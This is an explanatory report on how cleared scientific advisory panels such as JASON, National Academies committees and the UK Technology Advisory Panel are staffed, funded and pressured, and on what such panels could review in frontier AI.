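# Cleared scientific advisory panels such as JASON as models for expert review of frontier AI

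## What a cleared expert panel is, and what one would review in frontier AI

A cleared panel is a group of outside experts who hold government security clearances and advise a government on classified matters. The United States has used such panels since the early Cold War, mostly to have scientists review questions about weapons, intelligence and defence technology that officials did not want to discuss in public. The best known is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists founded in 1960. Much of what an outside reviewer would want to see in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is also secret. A clearance helps only with the secrets that belong to the government, and some belong to the companies that build the models.

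### Classification, clearance and need to know

Most US secrecy rules come from the president rather than Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) quotes Supreme Court language that traces this power mainly to the Constitution, and presidents have set the rules by executive order since at least 1940. The main order is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under it, an official with written authority may classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources, or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Expected "damage" makes a document Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret, and "exceptionally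 grave damage" makes it Top Secret. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment, or restrain competition. Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), a provision dating from 1994, requires a background investigation for access.

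A clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. Under the 2009 order, an agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know, meaning that their task requires the information. The order reserves the judgment about need to know to the executive branch. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance can therefore see a particular Top Secret document only if someone in government decides that the physicist's task requires it. Agencies can restrict access further. Special access programs limit a body of information to a small number of people, and intelligence agencies keep material derived from their sources and methods in separate compartments.

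The National Academies' *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions*, which their security office wrote for the outside experts on their committees, describes the rules for cleared members. A member's clearance lapses when the contract ends or the member leaves the project. Each classified visit to another facility needs approval and must relate to the contract. A visit involving compartmented intelligence also needs approval from the government sponsor (the agency that commissions and pays for a study and usually owns the report). By default, members may not take even unclassified notes during a classified session. They may not cite classified information even after it has leaked and spread online, and they are told to answer questions about it with "No comment." This last rule would matter to AI researchers, many of whom argue about models in public every week.

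The agency whose programme is under review may therefore also decide what the reviewers see. Under the 2009 order, anyone with authorised access to information who thinks its classification is improper may challenge it, with protection from retribution. But this right covers only material the person already holds, so a panel cannot contest the withholding of a document it has never heard of.

### JASON, the National Academies and the Defense Science Board

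JASON chooses its own members, called Jasons. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, handles its administration. Congress, in a statute headed *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*, describes JASON as a "private scientific advisory group". JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated 25 March, assesses research by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, on how their plutonium cores, or pits, change with age. It concludes that the plutonium is aging slowly and that the changes so far do not call present weapons performance into question. The study drew on information from NNSA laboratories, a military planning document and reports by an NNSA advisory committee, which shows how much even a panel that chooses its own members can depend on the agency under review for evidence.

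The National Academies are the private, congressionally chartered US academies of sciences, engineering and medicine, and they assemble a new committee of experts for each study. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on openness and balance in outside advisory committees, has a section for them. Appointments under it are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, explained in a report that lawmakers requested in 1998 that agencies may not use the Academies' advice unless the public also gets, among other things, minutes of closed meetings, copies of final reports and the names of external reviewers. Information exempt under freedom-of-information law can be withheld, which allows classified work. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis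 Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, a study for the Department of Defense, has a classified final report and a separate unclassified version. The intelligence agencies have also had a standing channel to the National Academies, the *Intelligence Community Studies Board*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsors.

The Defense Science Board was much closer to its client. It advised the Pentagon from 1956 until this year, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with the newer Defense Innovation Board, as the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) announced. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The secretary approves the merged board's members, who numbered 33 by the second published round of appointments, and an under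 secretary sets the topic of each study. The board operates under FACA, which allows some meetings to be closed. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) closed all three days of a May meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, on the ground that classified and unclassified material were too intertwined to discuss separately.

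### Government secrets and company secrets

A panel on frontier AI would deal with both government and company secrets. Government secrets include intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse models, knowledge of how weapons work, and results of classified tests. Company secrets include model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), training methods, unreleased results, and records of safety incidents.

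The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, contains an example of each. On the government side, it directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and signals-intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government owns these tests, so the ordinary rules apply. An outside computer scientist with the right clearance could study the test items and scores once an official found a need to know.

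Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how even its own model did, Breaking Defense (2026) noted. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that a company could receive the label based on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

A clearance would not give the same computer scientist access to a model that its developer has not yet released. The developer owns and controls the weights, so the 2009 order does not let officials classify them, and no official can determine a need to know on the company's behalf. Even when an agency or a committee holds company material, that material gets a different label. The National Academies' *Derivative Classification and Marking Training* (2022) lists "proprietary" under unclassified controlled information, separate from the three classification levels.

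The 2026 order's framework for such models is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, subject to terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The same section states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Earlier arrangements were also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the test results.

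The government does have other powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But that order does not give a reviewer the model's weights or the log of what went wrong during its training. An outside expert normally gets those through company-granted access, in which a developer shares confidential material under a private agreement, with no government clearance involved.

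The boundary between the two kinds of secret can move. When a company does contract work for an agency, officials may classify the results because they were produced for the government. A government test of a privately owned model likewise creates a government secret about a company's product.

A panel would need both security clearances and access from the developer to answer some of the most important questions, such as whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Reviewers would want to see what the model produces with its safeguards off, which only the developer can allow. A clearance would let them read threat assessments but not test the model. They would also want to know which steps actually stop such weapons programmes, and governments classify much of what they know about that. Without this information, reviewers could test the model for weeks and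 still not be sure which of its answers were dangerous.

### Four questions to put to a panel

Who chose the experts? Who could dismiss them? Did their advice change anything? Who was missing?

Who chooses the reviewers matters because few outsiders can check a secret report. Readers who cannot see the reasoning have to rely on the reviewers' competence and independence, which depend heavily on who picked them. Letting members choose new members protects a group like JASON from a sponsor who wants friendly reviewers, but they may keep choosing people from the founders' fields and circles of friends for decades. If a cabinet secretary appoints the members instead, the secretary can choose friendly reviewers.

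*National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue*, from the Association of American Universities, reports the removal of all 22 members of the board that governs the National Science Foundation. It also cites a count by *Nature* of more than 100 advisory committees to science agencies that the Trump administration has terminated. Most of these were not cleared panels. A cleared panel is more exposed in one respect, because if the sponsor ends the contract, the experts lose the right to see the evidence they were advising on.

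It is hard to establish whether advice changed anything, as the plutonium studies show. Liang (2026) recounts in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the NNSA justified its plans to make new pits partly by citing a two-page JASON assessment from 2019, which urged the government to re-establish production "expeditiously". The NNSA had already adopted its production plan in 2018, so the assessment cannot have been the reason for adopting it, though it may have helped to defend the plan before Congress. A citation in an official document is therefore weak evidence of effect unless the dates fit and there is some sign of what officials would otherwise have done.

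Of a panel's possible weaknesses, missing experts are the hardest to detect. Clearance rules exclude some candidates before the panel meets, and others decline because they do not want the restrictions on travel and speech. A report lists at most its authors, so a reader cannot tell whether the best-informed person in the field was ineligible, unwilling or unknown to the people choosing the panel.

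### The evidence, and how it came to be public

Charters, contracts and members' recollections give evidence of how sponsors staffed and paid the panels. Case histories show what happened when a panel and its sponsor fell out, and declassified studies can sometimes be compared with later decisions. Publication records give a rough measure of how much the public could read and how long it had to wait. There are a few comparisons of panels that had classified access with panels that studied the same subject without it. Workforce figures help to estimate whom a clearance requirement would exclude. The reviews of AI models that governments and companies have already run offer the most direct evidence, but they cover only a short period.

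All of it is limited because much of the record is still classified. The Federation of American Scientists, reviewing a 2006 book on JASON by the science writer Ann Finkbeiner, observed that the group did not publicise its membership, held closed meetings and produced mostly classified publications, so its impact was hard to assess. Finkbeiner got further than anyone before her by interviewing 36 Jasons, roughly half the membership, but interviews with willing members are no substitute for the classified documents.

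Even the unclassified part can be hard to get. The summary of the 2026 plutonium study has the word "Unclassified" in its title but carries a statement restricting it to the NNSA and its contractors. In July the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* reported that the copy released to the organisation, a critic of the pit programme, was entirely blacked out, and asked whether the agency was suppressing an unwelcome result. The NNSA released a readable summary on 7 August, as Liang reports, but continued to withhold the full study. The summary gave some support to both critics and supporters of the programme, finding that the pits are aging slowly but that the government should still establish the capacity to make new ones.

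The studies that become public are not a random sample. JASON first drew public attention through the leaked Pentagon Papers. Other studies surface because Congress demanded a summary, somebody filed a records request, or a member felt free to talk many years later. Each route favours some kinds of study over others. Suppose that 20 of 100 secret studies changed a policy, and that half of those 20 eventually become public, compared with one in ten of the other 80. Outsiders would then know of 18 studies, 10 of them influential, and might conclude that such panels change policy more than half the time, when the true figure is one in five. If agencies instead hide the studies that forced them to change course, outsiders would underestimate how often panels change policy. Nobody without access to the full set of reports can say which tendency is stronger, so the success rate among known cases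 is a poor guide to how often cleared panels succeed.

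## Charters, contracts and members' accounts: how the panels were staffed and paid

It is easier to find out how a panel was staffed and paid than whether officials followed its advice. Statutes and charters are public, and members talk more freely about their terms of work than about what they studied. Much of the detail about JASON comes from Finkbeiner's interviews with 36 Jasons for the 2006 book. The interviewees had reason to think well of a prestigious group they had agreed to join, and they also held things back. Panofsky (2006), a physicist and a Jason since 1965, observed in *The Jasons*, a review of the book, that Finkbeiner left some episodes incomplete, more out of deference to the interviewees than to protect secrets. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the calendar, the pay and the formal rules, which members had little reason to misdescribe, but weaker evidence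 about how often the group softened a finding or passed over a good candidate.

### A year in JASON

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the physicist John Wheeler and others tried to set up a full-time organisation for military research, but few colleagues were interested. Panofsky recounts that three other physicists, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, then proposed a group that professors could join while keeping their full-time university jobs. The group began in January 1960 and still schedules its work around teaching.

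In spring, members meet the agencies that want studies and settle on the questions. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), a question has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful. The answer has to be technical, meaning based on equations and arguments from scientific first principles. Jasons say they do not advise on policy, so an agency could ask whether a satellite would detect the infrared signature of a missile launch but could not usefully ask whether to sign a treaty. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist about to become head of the group in 2011, planned to tell sponsors that social-science studies were also a poor fit.

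In practice the limit is looser than that. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides about a JASON study from the previous summer, lists the six questions that the National Science Foundation had asked. Two of them were what general principles the foundation might use to draw up lists of sensitive research areas, and how designating such areas would affect researchers. Neither question is purely technical, and the Jasons recommended caution before the foundation restricted access to research, which is policy advice by most definitions. A panel on frontier AI would probably face many questions that mix science and policy, since "how dangerous is this model?" leads quickly to "should anyone release it?"

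Members do the main work over six weeks each summer in a secure building in La Jolla, California. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group* places the meetings at General Atomics, a defence and energy contractor. Members work on the problem together, other members criticise the drafts, and the sponsor receives the report by 1 October. A sponsor who asks a question in spring gets an answer within about half a year, whereas a National Academies report can take years, as Finkbeiner notes.

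JASON gives up some outside checking for that speed. The Jasons told Finkbeiner that their niche was classified science, which is done by small, isolated groups of government scientists and which agencies cannot send out for ordinary peer review. JASON's own classified reports have the same problem. The published accounts describe criticism from fellow members but mention no outside referees, so an error that most Jasons share could go undetected.

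Attendance is also a problem, because the work takes academics away from their research and families for six weeks every summer. Some members come only four days a week, skip summers or attend only for certain studies. Finkbeiner called this the group's biggest challenge, because sponsors and members both value the long in-person arguments.

### Who joined and what they earned

JASON had about 20 members at the start, 30 to 40 in 2011 by Finkbeiner's count, and about 65 in 2019. The group probably did not double between 2011 and 2019, because it already had about 70 members in 2006 if Finkbeiner's 36 interviewees were about half of the membership, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Jasons can stay on as senior advisers when they are no longer active, and it may be that only the higher figures include them.

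Members earned $850 a day in 2004 and reportedly $1,200 in 2019. US consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so the real rate hardly changed. At the 2004 rate, a member who worked five days a week for the full six weeks would have made about $25,500. Finkbeiner calls this a large amount but says Jasons could make ten times more as consultants to industry. Members say they come because they admire each other, enjoy working on topics that are new to all of them, and care about the country's security. These motives are self-reported, but the pay gap makes them more believable.

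JASON's founders were all physicists, most of them theorists. By the early 1970s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had moved into materials and computer science, and JASON began to add other specialists "after some acrimony", in Finkbeiner's words. It had computer scientists by the end of the 1980s and added biologists in the 1990s, when it also ran training sessions that taught physicists to sequence DNA. Physicists still made up half the members in 2011.

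Women joined even more slowly. JASON had no women until 1983, and they made up 10% of members in 2011. Of the 23 people who joined between 2010 and 2019, nine (39%) were women. Because members stay for so long, changes in recruitment take many years to show in the overall membership.

Critics have long described JASON as a closed elite. Panofsky writes that when JASON began, former colleagues from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, filled both the group and the agencies it advised. New members still join only by invitation from the group's own management. Some sponsors told Finkbeiner that Jasons were often arrogant and naive, but also that they were smart and reliably objective.

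DARPA ended its contract with JASON in a dispute over members, complaining that the group was too focused on physics. According to Physics Today's *JASON back in business with new defense contract*, the agency had wanted JASON to admit an engineer and two executives from Silicon Valley companies, and the group replied that the three did not meet its standards. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not check it. A frontier AI panel that applied academic standards in the same way could leave out people who have trained the largest models, since many of them work in companies and some publish little.

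Members may also share political views. Panofsky believed that most Jasons were "for arms control at heart" and that the military knew this and valued their objectivity anyway. His account deserves some weight because he was an insider who admired the group. Shared views do not make a calculation wrong, but when members choose their successors and referee each other's drafts, there may be nobody on the panel who wants to challenge an assumption they all like.

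### What protects JASON's independence, and what limits it

Long membership adds to the protection JASON gets from choosing its own members. Jasons can stay as long as they like unless the group's management asks them to leave, so they don't need to please an official to win another term. In 2011, Joyce had been a member for 14 years, which was still less than the median length of service. Long service also gives the group an institutional memory that agencies with high staff turnover may lack. In introducing JASON to an audience, Kemp and colleagues mention its "very long appointments" and retained history of problems and solutions.

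Most members have university jobs, so they would lose only part of a summer's income if a sponsor stopped paying, unlike the staff of a research company that works only for the government.

In 2011 JASON worked for five to ten sponsors at a time. About 40% of its questions came from a changing set of agencies, and the rest from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the intelligence agencies. JASON was therefore less dependent on any single sponsor than it had been before its split with DARPA, which had supplied nearly half of its budget.

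However, these customers all reach JASON through one contract. JASON needs an outside organisation to handle travel, security and money. The Institute for Defense Analyses did this until 1972, SRI until 1982, and MITRE has done it since, according to SNAC. The Pentagon gave MITRE an open-ended contract (IDIQ) under which agencies could order and fund individual studies (Lobner, 2019). The office that controls this contract can therefore cut off other agencies' access to JASON as well as its own. In 2019 the Pentagon declined to renew the contract and offered one for a single study instead. An official told the Federation of American Scientists (2019) that the single-study contract would not let other agencies commission work.

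Someone also has to pay for overhead that belongs to no particular study. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*, the Pentagon later requested no money for JASON even though Congress had directed it to keep using the group. The House added $3 million for overhead. A cleared AI panel with five sponsors could fail in the same way if one agency held the contract and the others had no means of paying.

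Sponsors also influence the work in less visible ways. They decide what to ask, and several told Finkbeiner that they go to JASON only when they really want the answer, which suggests that an agency that would rather not know can avoid asking. Congress has sometimes required a review by refusing to renew a programme's funding until JASON does one. Sponsors can also affect recruitment without naming candidates. Joyce planned to list each member's expertise as keywords and ask regular customers which ones they needed most. This is sensible for a group that wants to be useful, but it means customers help decide which fields JASON covers.

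The sponsor usually owns the finished report, so it also decides who may read it. If an agency quotes a favourable sentence from a classified study and leaves out the next one, the members who wrote it cannot publish the rest. JASON's independence therefore covers what members write much more than what happens to it afterwards. Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011, according to Finkbeiner.

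### How the National Academies run a classified study

The National Academies put far more of their procedure in writing, partly because a statute requires it. The U.S. Code (2024) excludes committees created by the National Academy of Sciences from FACA's general definition of "advisory committee". They fall under a separate section, *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Public Administration*, which Congress added in 1997. It requires disclosure to the public and no actual management or control of the committee by any agency or federal officer.

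A National Academies study begins with a sponsor and a written statement of task. The committee may not go beyond that statement, and all the sponsors must agree to any substantive change, according to the Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*. The Academies promise not to accept work that appears to have a foregone conclusion. Sponsors pay for the study, but the experts serve as volunteers, unlike JASON's members, who receive a daily fee.

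The Academies choose the committee and publish members' names and short biographies for public comment. Appointees must declare relevant conflicts of interest. A person with a conflict may serve only if the Academies disclose it promptly and consider it unavoidable. The committee must also be "fairly balanced". The Academies judge whether a conflict is unavoidable and whether the committee is balanced, and the law requires only their "best efforts".

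The statute allows secrecy for some meetings, documents and report text, but not for members' names, so outsiders can check the Academies' judgment. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, examined the members of one committee working on a study unrelated to national security. In POGO's account, two of the 14 had disclosed conflicts and another seven had undisclosed ties. The case shows that written conflict rules can fail. Publishing names matters because POGO could not have checked a panel whose membership was secret.

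Members also need clearances for a classified study, which gives the sponsor agency some control over who takes part. The National Academies tell cleared members to report foreign travel and attend briefings before and after it. Members update their background questionnaire every five years, and automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases for as long as they are eligible. If a check raises an alert, the sponsor investigates and decides whether to suspend or revoke the clearance. The sponsor can therefore exclude a member from the classified work, even though the rule against agency control bars it from managing the committee. There is no sign that sponsors have used this power against critics on Academies committees.

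As the committee gathers evidence and writes, members use notebooks that the Academies' security office issues and that stay in the secure area. They have to mark the classification of what they write in the notebooks and in drafts and working papers, according to the National Academies' training slides. Members cannot decide for themselves what is secret, so they have to carry over the markings of their sources or follow an official guide. Two unclassified facts can become classified when combined, if together they reveal something that neither does alone. A committee may therefore be unable to publish a conclusion it reached from public facts.

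Peer review comes before the sponsor sees the report. Outside experts, whose identities the committee does not know at this stage, comment in writing on the whole draft. One or two other experts judge whether the committee has dealt with the comments. The National Academies then allow only minor editorial corrections. Sponsors get no opportunity to suggest changes, according to the National Academies (2016). In a classified study, reviewers need clearances to read the secret parts, and the marking rules also apply to their comments. The clearance requirement shrinks the pool of possible reviewers, but the review still brings in people who did not write the report.

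If secrecy rules prevent release of the full report, the statute requires the Academies to publish an abbreviated version. One example is a study of cybersecurity research for US agencies, which was planned as an unclassified report with a classified annex if necessary, according to CPS-VO's *National Research Council Study of Cybersecurity Science*. The committee published its main report first and then did further work for the annex. The public also received a shortened version of that part. Readers could tell that material was missing because the title identified it as an abbreviated version of a classified report, according to beSpacific's *Additional Observations on Foundational Cybersecurity Research*.

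The National Academies acknowledged in the preface that scheduling had kept some members out of the later phase. A list of committee members can therefore overstate how many people worked on the secret part. The gap could be much larger on an AI panel where only some members had clearances.

### A board inside the Pentagon and a panel for the overseer

Pentagon officials chose the members and topics of the Defense Science Board, and they do the same for the new board formed in this year's merger. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) described the merger as an attempt to "streamline" advice. The new board's charter, the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, allows up to 40 members and estimates four meetings a year. The board ends within two years unless the department renews it.

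Officials who choose the experts and the topic are likely to have some reason to read the report, but the experts' closeness to the agency can make them too polite. A JASON sponsor gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example in which an agency's own advisory board hesitates to condemn a technology that the director wants, and recommends more research instead. The director suspects this and takes the problem to JASON. The example comes from a satisfied JASON customer and names no real board, so it is weak evidence about the Defense Science Board. It does suggest why an agency might pay for outside advice when it already has its own advisers.

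Britain has tried a different arrangement for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the police and the intelligence agencies use intrusive powers, with the help of an office known as IPCO. The Technology Advisory Panel explains the technology to the commissioner and the other judges at IPCO. Its members see secret work at agencies such as GCHQ, the signals-intelligence service, and MI5, the domestic security service, but the commissioner appoints them. *Part 8 Oversight arrangements* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the commissioner decide how many members the panel has and gives the members the same powers as the judges to require information.

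People cannot apply to join the panel. The panel discusses which skills it needs, the chair advises, and the commissioner decides, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, a 2025 article based on an interview with the chair, computer scientist Muffy Calder. Candidates go through "developed vetting", the most intrusive level of British clearance. Members' contracts are for 20 days a year. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* records that the panel's five members worked an average of 25 days each that year at an agreed daily rate, with help from a half-time civil servant. That is about 125 expert days in total, compared with about 1,050 if 35 Jasons attended for a full summer.

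The panel can raise subjects on its own initiative, and Calder described looking out for new technologies before the agencies adopt them. Its advice is not binding, and the commissioner can decide a case without asking for it. Computer Weekly understood that the commissioner had not consulted the panel before approving a secret order that affected the encryption of Apple users' data. Calder could not comment on the case but said the panel was consulted appropriately.

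The panel has never used its legal powers to demand information either, and Calder put more emphasis on trust. The agencies have not always deserved that trust. IPCO told the BBC that MI5 had misled it into changing a draft report. Someone who read only the statute, which grants strong powers of access, might overestimate how hard the panel presses agencies for information. But the power may still be useful, since an agency may cooperate because it knows the power exists.

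Critics also say that the panel is too close to the people it helps to oversee. In 2025 three of the six members were academics, and the other three had backgrounds in intelligence or the defence industry. IPCO (2026) announced that two of those three were due to leave in 2026. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* now lists three academics and two people who have worked for government agencies. Such experience helps members know what to look for on an inspection, but it can also make them slower to doubt former colleagues. IPCO publishes a record of members' outside interests, so readers can judge some of this themselves, but the commissioner decides which advice to publish.

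Even here, the agencies under review can affect who is appointed. IPCO once tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. MI5 objected that Kind's work with privacy groups raised doubts about trustworthiness, and the Home Office refused Kind a clearance. Computer Weekly reports that a court later found the refusal unfair, but IPCO had already abandoned the appointment. Kind would have joined IPCO's staff rather than the panel, but the panel's candidates need clearances too.

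The table sets out the formal arrangements for all four panels.

| | JASON | National Academies committee | Defense Science Board and its successor | UK Technology Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks members | JASON's own steering committee | The Academies, with public notice and comment | The Pentagon | The commissioner, on the chair's advice |
| Who pays | Several agencies, normally through one contract | The sponsor pays for the study; members volunteer | The Pentagon | The commissioner's office, at a daily rate |
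| Who sets the question | The sponsor proposes; JASON can decline | The sponsor and the Academies agree on a statement of task | A Pentagon official | The commissioner, though the panel can raise subjects |
| Who owns the report | Usually the sponsor | The Academies, though the government controls classified content | The Pentagon | The commissioner decides on publication |
| Who can dismiss | JASON can drop a member; the Pentagon can end the contract | The Academies; the sponsor can revoke a clearance | The Pentagon | The commissioner, under the terms of appointment |

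JASON and the National Academies have the most control over their own membership, though the government can still cut off either group's access to secrets. The British panel has stronger formal protection, because Parliament created it by statute and its members are not employed by the agencies that hold the secrets. But it is very small, and it relies on a judge to ask for its advice.

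## Case histories of pressure on the panels, including the 2019 contract loss

US officials have used most of their powers over outside advisers at least once. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. One Pentagon office cancelled JASON's contract in 2002, and another declined to renew it in 2019. Two defence secretaries have dismissed the members of the Defense Science Board since 2021. JASON fared best, mainly because other agencies wanted its studies.

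### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for US nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman decided to go ahead with the bomb.

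Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a clearance, which the commission suspended in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned his past links to Communists, but they also covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. A three-member board found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring the clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before the clearance was due to expire.

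The commission could have kept its secrets from Oppenheimer much more easily. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had served on the same committee, told the hearing that officials could just stop consulting Oppenheimer if they did not want his advice.

It is hard to say how much Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb contributed to the loss of his clearance. Two of the three board members called his conduct on the hydrogen bomb disturbing, but the commissioners wrote that they based their decision on his character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb. Other scientists on the committee had given the same advice and kept their clearances, so advice alone was probably not enough to disqualify an adviser. But Oppenheimer was the most prominent of them, and his past was easy to attack.

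Oppenheimer lost his security clearance even though leading scientists testified on his behalf. The clearance system itself weakened his defence, because his lead lawyer had no clearance and could not see all the evidence. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on the ground that the process had been unfair and had broken the Atomic Energy Commission's own rules.

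### JASON's break with DARPA, 2002

The dispute over DARPA's three candidates for JASON membership began in late 2001. DARPA had sponsored JASON since the group began, and it had strong leverage because it provided about $1.5 million a year and other agencies' money reached JASON through it. Finkbeiner writes that if JASON did not accept the three, it would have "no channel and no money". JASON refused, and DARPA cancelled the contract.

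Besides calling JASON too focused on physics, a DARPA spokesperson said it could not adjust to the post-Cold War world. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, called this "nonsense" and pointed to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers who had joined. *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that several members suspected DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. Neither explanation fits very well, because adding three people to a group of about 50 would have done little to change the balance of fields, and the three could not have run the agenda by themselves. But if DARPA had succeeded in placing them, it could have proposed more members later. DARPA declined to discuss the dispute, so its motive is still unclear.

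JASON needed a decision by 1 April to hold its spring meeting as planned. On 26 March, Representative Rush Holt wrote to senior members of two House defence committees that letting the Pentagon choose JASON's members would compromise its objectivity. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reproduces the letter. The defence secretary's office asked the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which ranked just above DARPA, whether JASON was worth keeping, and that office thought it was. Physics Today reported that the research and engineering office signed a $3.3 million contract on 10 May, about a month before the summer session, and that JASON had about 15 studies to work on.

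JASON could refuse DARPA because its members were tenured professors who did not depend on the contract for their income, and because other customers were waiting. It also had influential friends. Steven Koonin, the chair, was surprised by how many people with no direct connection to the group came forward to support it. A new panel on AI might also have tenured professors, but it would probably lack the allies JASON had gained over 40 years.

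JASON remained vulnerable after the rescue because its work still ran through a single Pentagon contract, now under the research and engineering office. Seventeen years later, that office declined to renew the contract.

### How one cancelled contract stopped everyone's studies

JASON's contract in 2019 was open-ended and provided no money by itself. An official told Steven Aftergood, a secrecy researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, that agencies place "task orders" on such a contract, and that each order works like a small contract of its own. An agency that wanted a JASON study could open a new order without negotiating from scratch. A separate order paid for managing the programme, including running all studies and meetings.

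The five-year contract ended on 31 March 2019. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the Pentagon had begun the process of replacing the contract the previous November and planned to announce a winner in mid-March. On 28 March it cancelled the competition. The contracting officer, Sharon Hilton, told MITRE that the research and engineering office now needed only one study, so a new open-ended contract did "not make economic sense at this time". Her letter, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (Hilton, 2019), offered MITRE a single study on electronic warfare, probably to be held in the Washington area. The Pentagon would not extend the management order.

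Hilton set no date for JASON to shut down, but the management order was due to expire on 30 April. Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb confirmed that the office would then have no contract with MITRE for JASON. MITRE took the letter as an instruction to stop and told Defense One that it was "ceasing our support of the JASON program" (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, 2019).

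A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON was set up for 10 to 15 studies a year and could not continue with only the one. Someone has to maintain secure rooms and computers, look after clearances and organise meetings however many studies there are. The Pentagon's management order for JASON in 2026 is worth up to $7.0 million for the year. Spread over a dozen studies, that comes to less than $600,000 each, but if there were only one study, its budget would have to cover a large part of the total.

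The decision therefore affected JASON customers that had no say in it, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs US spy satellites), the Census Bureau and the NNSA. These agencies still had questions, and some had money, but they had no ready way to spend it on JASON.

The public found out on 9 April, twelve days after Hilton's letter, when Representative Jim Cooper asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty at a House hearing whether she knew that the Pentagon had terminated the contract. Gordon-Hagerty headed the NNSA, one of JASON's main customers, but apparently did not have the full story. She knew that "something was going on" and had asked her staff to find out more.

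### Why the Pentagon dropped JASON

Babb told Defense News that the Pentagon ended the open-ended contract because the department's requirements had changed and because doing so made "the most economic sense". The Pentagon said it still wanted independent technical advice and might buy single studies in future.

The savings could not have been large by Pentagon standards. Levinson's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* puts average spending on JASON at $6.6 million a year from fiscal 2014. The Pentagon was then asking for about $104 billion for research and engineering, or roughly $16,000 for every dollar spent on JASON. The open-ended contract need not cost anything either, and the Pentagon committed no money when it awarded a new one in 2021.

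It is not entirely clear whose money ending the contract would have saved. Defense One reported that other agencies ordered and funded their own studies. If so, the Pentagon was giving up a service that others largely paid for. Levinson found that the Pentagon accounted for all the recorded spending between fiscal 2014 and 2018, which makes the economic argument seem stronger. Both could be right if other agencies transferred money to the Pentagon and it was recorded as Pentagon spending.

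Critics suspected that JASON had given unwelcome advice. Aftergood speculated that its disagreements with government policies had played a part in the decision, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The decision also fitted a pattern, since the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. The Federation of American Scientists later named Mike Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, as the official who refused to renew the sponsorship. None of these accounts identifies a study that angered anyone.

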